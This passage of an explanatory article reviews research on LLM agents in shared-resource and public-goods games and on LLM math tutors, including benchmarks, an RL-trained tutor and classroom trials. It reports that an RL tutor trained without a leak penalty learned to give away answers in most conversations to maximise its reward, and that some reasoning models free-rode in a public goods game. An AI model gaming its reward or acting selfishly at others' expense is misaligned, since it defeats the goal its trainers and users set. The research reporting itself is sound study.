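The criticism also matters for other benchmarks that generate new questions, such as MathGAP. New questions prevent a model from memorising the answers, but it can still learn patterns in how the questions are generated. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) also points out that CLadder supplies the graph and all the necessary numbers. Someone trying to find out whether a medicine works must first decide which variables matter, and a fresh set of CLadder questions would not test that.

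### Five agents and a lake

The work on cooperation begins with overfishing. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents, all running on the same language model, share a lake. It starts with 100 tons of fish, the most it can hold. Each month goes as follows:

1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch.
2. The catches take place at the same time, and everyone learns who took what.
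3. The agents discuss the situation in ordinary language.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses for good.

Ignoring collapse, the rule for regrowth is:

*next month's stock = min(100, 2 × (stock − total catch))*

If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills to 100. If each takes 14 tons, 30 remain and grow back only to 60. The agents can then take no more than 6 tons each without shrinking the stock further. If each tries to take 14 again, the total of 70 tons exceeds the 60 in the lake, so they exhaust the stock and the fishing ends.

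A run lasts up to 12 months. The team also retold the game with sheep on a pasture and with factories polluting a river, keeping the mathematics the same. They tested 15 models, running each one five times on each story. GPT-4o kept its resource going for the full year in 8 of 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, the open model Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Smaller models such as Llama-3-8B ruined every resource in the first month.

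Discussion helped the models that had some success. When the team removed it, overuse rose by 22%. More than half of what the agents said was negotiation, and they usually agreed on a limit at or below what the resource could sustain. But the first catch comes before the first discussion, so discussion can't help a group that empties the lake on its first catch.

The other remedy was universalization, the practice in moral philosophy of judging an action by asking "What if everybody does that?" The team added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by four months. The sentence also gave the agents the safe limit as a number, so some of the gain may have come from their not having to calculate it. The team's tests make this plausible, since models better at calculating the limit also tended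 to survive longer.

Even a successful group was fairly fragile. When the team added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) independently repeated part of the experiment, running the fishing story three times per model. Their results agree with the original on both main points, though three runs are few. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo again lasted the year, and the smaller models again failed. The universalization sentence again helped several of the smaller models, and took GPT-4o-mini, which was not in the original study, from one month to twelve.

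### Paying into a common pot

In the lake scenario, greed soon hurts the greedy agent too. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Sachan, Jin and Schölkopf coauthored, studied a harder case, a public goods game in which an agent gains by being selfish in every round. The game was adapted from a 2006 experiment with people.

Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round an agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6, and its members share it equally. For an agent that contributes *c* tokens in a group of *N*, the payoff is:

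*20 − c + 1.6 × (sum of all contributions) / N*

If all seven agents contribute everything, each ends with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But an agent gets back only 1.6 / 7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes. An agent that keeps its 20 tokens while the other six contribute everything ends with 47.4.

Before contributing, each agent chooses between two groups with separate pots. In the "sanctioning institution", members get 20 more tokens that they can keep or spend on each other. Spending one token either gives another member one token or takes away three. The other group has no rewards or punishments. Agents can't talk, and their labels change every round, so they can't build reputations.

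The table counts contributions of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding | Choice of sanctioning institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
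| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

The five reasoning models, listed in the last five rows, all contributed less than the four conventional models. People in the 2006 experiment contributed an average of 18.3 tokens and used punishment more than rewards, whereas every model used rewards more.

The models' explanations suggest why some contributed little, though an explanation may differ from what produced the choice. o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, which is the textbook solution for a selfish player. Agents in groups that cooperated more over time appealed to the common good much more often. The prompt didn't tell the agents what to aim for, but it did call the task "a public goods game", which may have led to the textbook answer. When the team presented the game as a story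 to o1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, their behaviour stayed largely the same.

The title overstates the evidence. The reasoning models differ from the others in much more than reasoning, so comparing them isn't an intervention in the sense that Jin and Schölkopf's causal work requires. The closest thing to an intervention is changing o3-mini's effort setting, and the average contribution rose with more reasoning. This evidence is also weak, because the high-effort version, like o1-preview, was run only once. The study does show that stronger reasoning did not by itself make these models cooperative.

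This is compatible with the results from the lake, where the more capable models did better. An agent that thinks ahead there has a selfish reason for restraint and can discuss it with the others, while in the public goods game it mostly finds that it can leave the contributing to someone else.

### What the games can predict

Unlike the simulated fishermen in GovSim, a real agent has an owner, instructions and people to answer to. The best evidence that this difference matters comes from Curvo and colleagues, who replaced the lake with a mathematically equivalent scenario, a shared house where rubbish piles up and the agents must remove it. Most models that had ruined the lake within two months now lasted the full year, and some proposed a rota. A survival rate from GovSim therefore can't be a general measure of how cooperative a model is, because changing the story can change the result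 this much.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) replays a human experiment with language models. As the title indicates, a group of models can resemble a human group overall while its members do not behave like individual people.

The games are more useful for finding what can go wrong and which changes help. Curvo and colleagues found that four DeepSeek-V3 agents could persuade one GPT-4o-mini agent to fish sustainably, but a single DeepSeek-V3 agent could not save a group of four GPT-4o-minis. Anyone planning to mix cheap and expensive models can treat this as a warning, though not as a forecast. Researchers continue to build on GovSim. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to study relationships between agents, and Jin and Guzman Piedrahita have co-written a 2026 paper on elected leaders.

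### Moral choices in 107 languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2024), Sachan, Jin, Schölkopf and colleagues also asked 19 models, in 107 languages, whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They compared the answers with about 40 million human judgments from an earlier online experiment, looking at six preferences, such as for the young over the old or for more lives over fewer. Distance from human preferences could range from 0 (identical) to 2.45, and only three models, all versions of Llama 3, scored below 0.6. GPT-4o-mini was the furthest away, mainly because it nearly always chose the same side on questions that divided people. Most models were no further from human choices in languages with few speakers than in widely spoken ones, though their answers varied by language. The researchers don't treat the human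 judgments as a standard of what is right.

Piatti et al. and Guzman Piedrahita et al. both present their games as relevant to AI safety, a view not necessarily Sachan's own.

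## Can language models teach, on his group's evidence?

Sachan's thesis was about programs that pass school exams, but teaching a child to pass one takes different skills. A language model can solve an exercise and still tutor badly, by giving the answer away or by missing the pupil's mistake. Here is an invented illustration:

> A shop sells pens at 3 francs each and takes 2 francs off any order of more than five pens. How much do six pens cost?

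A pupil answers 6 francs, explaining that each pen costs 3 − 2 = 1 franc. The correct answer is 16, because the discount applies once to the whole order. A tutor could reply in several ways:

- "Not quite. Six pens cost 18 francs, and 18 − 2 = 16." This is correct, but it leaves the pupil nothing to work out.
- "Well done, 6 × 1 is 6." The multiplication is right, but the tutor has missed the mistake.
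- "Does the shop take 2 francs off each pen, or off the whole order?" This points to the mistake and lets the pupil fix it.

Education researchers use the word *scaffolding* for help that guides a pupil towards an answer without revealing it, as the question about the discount does.

Sachan's main collaborators on tutoring are Manu Kapur, ETH's professor of learning sciences and higher education, and Iryna Gurevych, who heads an NLP lab at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Mačina and Nico Daheim, a member of Gurevych's lab, led most of the early papers. Kapur is known for "productive failure", the idea that pupils can learn more if they struggle with a problem before anyone shows them the method. Romain Puech, Sachan, Kapur and others have tried to steer language models towards teaching this way.

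### Conversations with a simulated pupil

Training a tutor requires examples of good tutoring, which are scarce. Recording real lessons raises privacy problems, and untrained crowdworkers tend to teach badly. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *MathDial*, therefore paired human teachers with a language model that played the pupil:

1. ChatGPT solved each word problem 50 times, and the team kept a solution with its most common wrong answer.
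2. Another OpenAI model, InstructGPT, played a pupil of about 12 who had made that mistake.
3. A teacher chatted with the "pupil" until the problem was solved or time ran out. Before each message, the teacher chose a type of move: focusing the pupil on the next step, probing the pupil's understanding, telling part of the answer, or general talk.

In this way 91 teachers produced 2,861 conversations. By their own account, they cleared up the confusion in almost 89% of them, usually through scaffolding questions. They revealed most of the answer in about 14%.

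The team then trained small models on these conversations. Expert raters found that 89% of the replies from one of them, a 780-million-parameter version of Google's Flan-T5, were correct, compared with 98% for the human teachers and 43% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT also revealed the solution 66% of the time.

The researchers also ran whole lessons with the simulated pupil, because single replies don't show whether a pupil makes progress. The table gives the results after ten turns, including for a "tutor" that asked only "What is the next step?"

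| Tutor | Pupil reached the answer | Tutor told the answer first |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the next step?" | 25% | 0% |
| Flan-T5, trained on MathDial | 39% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 53% | 32% |
| Human teachers | 82% | 4% |

The trained model gave away far fewer answers than ChatGPT, but its pupils solved fewer problems. Some of ChatGPT's pupils may have succeeded just by repeating what it had told them. The human teachers did much better than either model, while giving away as few answers as the trained model.

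### Finding the mistake before replying

A tutoring model normally has to find the mistake, choose an approach and word a reply all at once. In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) split this work between two models. One checks the pupil's solution, and the other uses the result to write the reply. In the pen example, the first model might produce "The pupil took the discount off each pen", and the second could turn that into a question.

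For this work, teachers marked the first wrong step in 1,002 solutions from MathDial. The same task was hard for language models. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.56 out of 1, and 0.70 when the team also supplied a correct solution.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the results of the check in three forms: a broad label such as "careless", a written description of the error, or an alignment that matched the pupil's steps with those of a correct solution. Four teachers then rated replies in 40 conversations without knowing who or what had written them.

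| Basis for the reply | Points to the mistake | Factually correct | Offers a next step without giving the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 30% | 37.5% | 30% |
| Label | 27.5% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| Description | 57.5% | 62.5% | 45% |
| Alignment | 57.5% | 60% | 27.5% |
| *Human teacher's reply* | 35% | 45% | 42.5% |

The description helped on all three measures, and the gains in the first two columns are large enough to take seriously even with only 40 conversations. The apparent advantage over human teachers is much less convincing. The teachers' replies came from MathDial, where earlier raters judged 98% of a sample correct, compared with 45% here. The raters in this study also agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance.

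### Solving and teaching on one scale

Hiring teachers to rate every new model is slow and expensive, so the group built *MathTutorBench*, an automatic benchmark with seven tasks in three areas. It tests whether a model can solve problems and break them into guiding questions, whether it can judge, locate and correct a pupil's mistakes, and whether it can write a good next reply.

There is no single correct reply to a pupil, so Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, trained a small model to score replies. They used pairs of replies to train it to give the better teaching a higher score. On 482 new pairs, it scored an expert teacher's reply higher than a novice's 84% of the time. Larger general-purpose models that the team prompted to act as judges chose the expert's reply less than 70% of the time.

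In the table, the scaffolding columns show how often the scoring model preferred a language model's reply to a human teacher's.

| Model | Problems solved | Scaffolding | Scaffolding, longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro (Google's tutoring model) | 94% | 64% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 63% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 6% | 5% |
| SocraticLM (tutoring model) | 73% | 39% | 28% |
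| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 45% |

The paper describes a trade-off between solving and teaching. The best evidence is SocraticLM, which other researchers made by training Qwen2.5-Math to tutor. The training raised its scaffolding score from 6% to 39% but lowered its solving score from 88% to 73%. The full table doesn't show a general trade-off, though. LearnLM has the highest solving score and ties for the highest scaffolding score with Llama 3.2 3B, which is the worst at solving. A safer conclusion is that solving ability is a poor predictor of teaching ability.

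Instructions also greatly affect some models' scores. GPT-4o's scaffolding score rose from 50% to 82% when the prompt listed good teaching habits, such as nudging pupils and not overwhelming them. A low score can therefore reflect a lack of instructions rather than an inability to teach.

These models are now old, but newer ones seem to have a similar weakness. In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on a different benchmark for school mathematics. The models excelled at tasks with checkable answers but struggled to apply principles of teaching.

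### A reward for holding back

If language models give answers away because their training rewards answers, a different reward might make them better tutors. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* using reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes it more likely to repeat those that score well.

Their tutor was Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B played the pupil. For each of 10,000 mathematics problems, the two held eight separate conversations of up to 16 turns. At the end of each conversation, the tutor received a reward:

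*reward = s + (p − 1) × λ*

Here *s* is the share of the pupil's final attempts that are correct. Another language model judges whether the tutor leaked the answer and whether its teaching was helpful. If every judgment is favourable, *p* is 1 and the tutor keeps all of *s*. Otherwise *p* is 0 and the tutor loses λ, a penalty the researchers choose.

Suppose one tutor tells the pupil the answer, so every attempt is correct, while another gives only hints, and 60% of attempts are correct. Without a penalty, telling scores 1 and hinting scores 0.6. With λ at 0.75, telling scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, which is less than the 0.6 for hinting.

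The next table shows results on 500 new problems. The teaching score comes from the MathTutorBench scoring model, which was not used in the training.

| Tutor | Rise in pupil's solve rate (points) | Conversations with a leaked answer | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
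| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

Without a penalty for leaking the answer, the tutor learned to do so in nine conversations out of ten. Even a moderate penalty mostly stopped this, and the pupil still improved more than twice as much as with the untrained model. The paper describes its small tutor's performance as similar to LearnLM's, but the small tutor's pupils solved many more problems, while LearnLM leaked less and had the higher teaching score.

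The researchers also report that the training did little harm to the model's own reasoning. That holds for the version they tested on standard benchmarks, which lost 0.7 points on a set of school word problems. But two other versions scored 79% and 83% on MathTutorBench's solving task, down from 87%.

The biggest weakness is the simulated pupil, Llama, which answers the final question with the whole conversation in its context. A higher solve rate therefore shows that the conversation contained useful help, but not that anyone would remember the method a week later. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a single simulated pupil can't represent the variety of real ones and that they haven't tested the tutor on children.

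Some of the group's 2026 work addresses differences between learners. *PATS* is about matching a tutor's strategy to the pupil's personality, since a mismatch can do harm. Its first author is Donya Rooein of Bocconi University in Milan, and its co-authors include Pal Chowdhury and Sachan.

### What teachers thought of the tutors

In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people with teaching experience to compare human and AI tutors. The human tutoring came from MathDial and the AI tutoring from MWPTutor, an earlier system by Pal Chowdhury, Zouhar and Sachan in which an ordinary program controls the lesson and GPT-4 writes the tutor's words. The team used MWPTutor because GPT-4o on its own had trouble with 6 of 30 problems.

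The 35 raters compared 210 pairs of conversations, with five raters per pair, and didn't know that any of the tutors was a machine. For each quality, a pair's score could run from −5, if all five preferred the human, to 5, if all five preferred the AI. The average was 0.65 for empathy, 0.55 for both scaffolding and conciseness, and 0.25 for engagement. These preferences are small on a ten-point range, though all except the one for engagement were statistically significant.

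The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the human tutors. They knew their pupil was a program, so they had little reason to be encouraging, and they typed without a spellchecker. The raters saw only the first five turns, and they often chose MWPTutor as more concise even when its conversation was longer. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, a 2026 paper on Socratic tutoring, cites evidence that leading models do poorly at subtasks such as modelling what a pupil knows, a weakness that preference ratings may not reveal.

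Three language models rated the same pairs and overwhelmingly favoured MWPTutor, but their scores correlated only weakly with the human ones. This is a reason for caution about any method that relies on language models to judge teaching, including the reinforcement-learning tutor, although that tutor's judges had the narrower task of spotting leaks and unhelpful replies.

### Eight weeks of homework in Verona

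The group's strongest evidence about real learning comes from a randomized trial at a technical institute in Verona, reported in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, 2025). The trial included 76 pupils in four English classes, all with the same teacher. Two classes were in the third year, with a median age of 16, and two were in the fifth, with a median age of 18.

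Within each class, the researchers randomly assigned pupils to groups balanced by their reported English marks. For eight weeks, 39 pupils typed their usual homework into a website, while 37 covered the same material in a chat with GPT-4. Everyone attended the same lessons. The teacher supplied the purpose of each exercise, a description and an example, which GPT-4 used to plan the session.

Pupils with the GPT-4 tutor found homework more interesting and felt better supported, both by about 0.6 standard deviations. They typed a median of 143 words per chat, compared with 74 per assignment in the other group. At the end, 32 of 35 wanted to keep the tutor, and the three who didn't were about to leave school. The researchers found at most 14 faulty messages among about 4,000, but GPT-4 revealed the answer to 365 of 1,549 questions.

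The results for learning are less clear. On multiple-choice tests before and after the trial, the GPT-4 group gained 0.25 standard deviations more than the other group, which could easily be chance (p = 0.156). The third-year pupils gained 0.60 more (p = 0.044), and the fifth-year pupils showed no difference. The paper's title is based on the third-year result, which is fragile because it comes from 39 pupils and is one of three statistical tests for improvement only. A test that also allowed for harm would give a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

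The results may have differed between the year groups because of what the pupils practised. The younger ones did grammar exercises with definite answers, much like the test, while the older ones wrote about history and literature. Among the younger pupils, those who typed more also learned more, and once the researchers adjusted for the amount typed, having GPT-4 made no significant difference. The tutor may therefore have helped mainly by getting pupils to practise more.

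The pupils all came from one school and were mostly girls. Pupils in different groups sat in the same classroom, so they could share what they learned. The trial also compared GPT-4 with homework that teachers at the school rarely mark in detail, so it doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with a human tutor.

An earlier trial in high-school mathematics shows why it matters to test pupils without the tutor. According to Tech & Learning's *High school math students used a GPT-4 AI tutor. They did worse*, pupils with plain GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in the exam. Pupils with a version set up as a tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same as everyone else in the exam.

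*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial of Google's LearnLM in UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. Unlike the Verona trial, this one included a comparison with human tutors. Researchers randomly gave pupils on the mathematics platform Eedi either pre-written hints or a one-to-one chat, then randomly assigned each chat to an expert human tutor or to LearnLM. The paper's conclusion is favourable, but a human tutor supervised LearnLM's sessions, so the trial can't show how well the model would teach alone.
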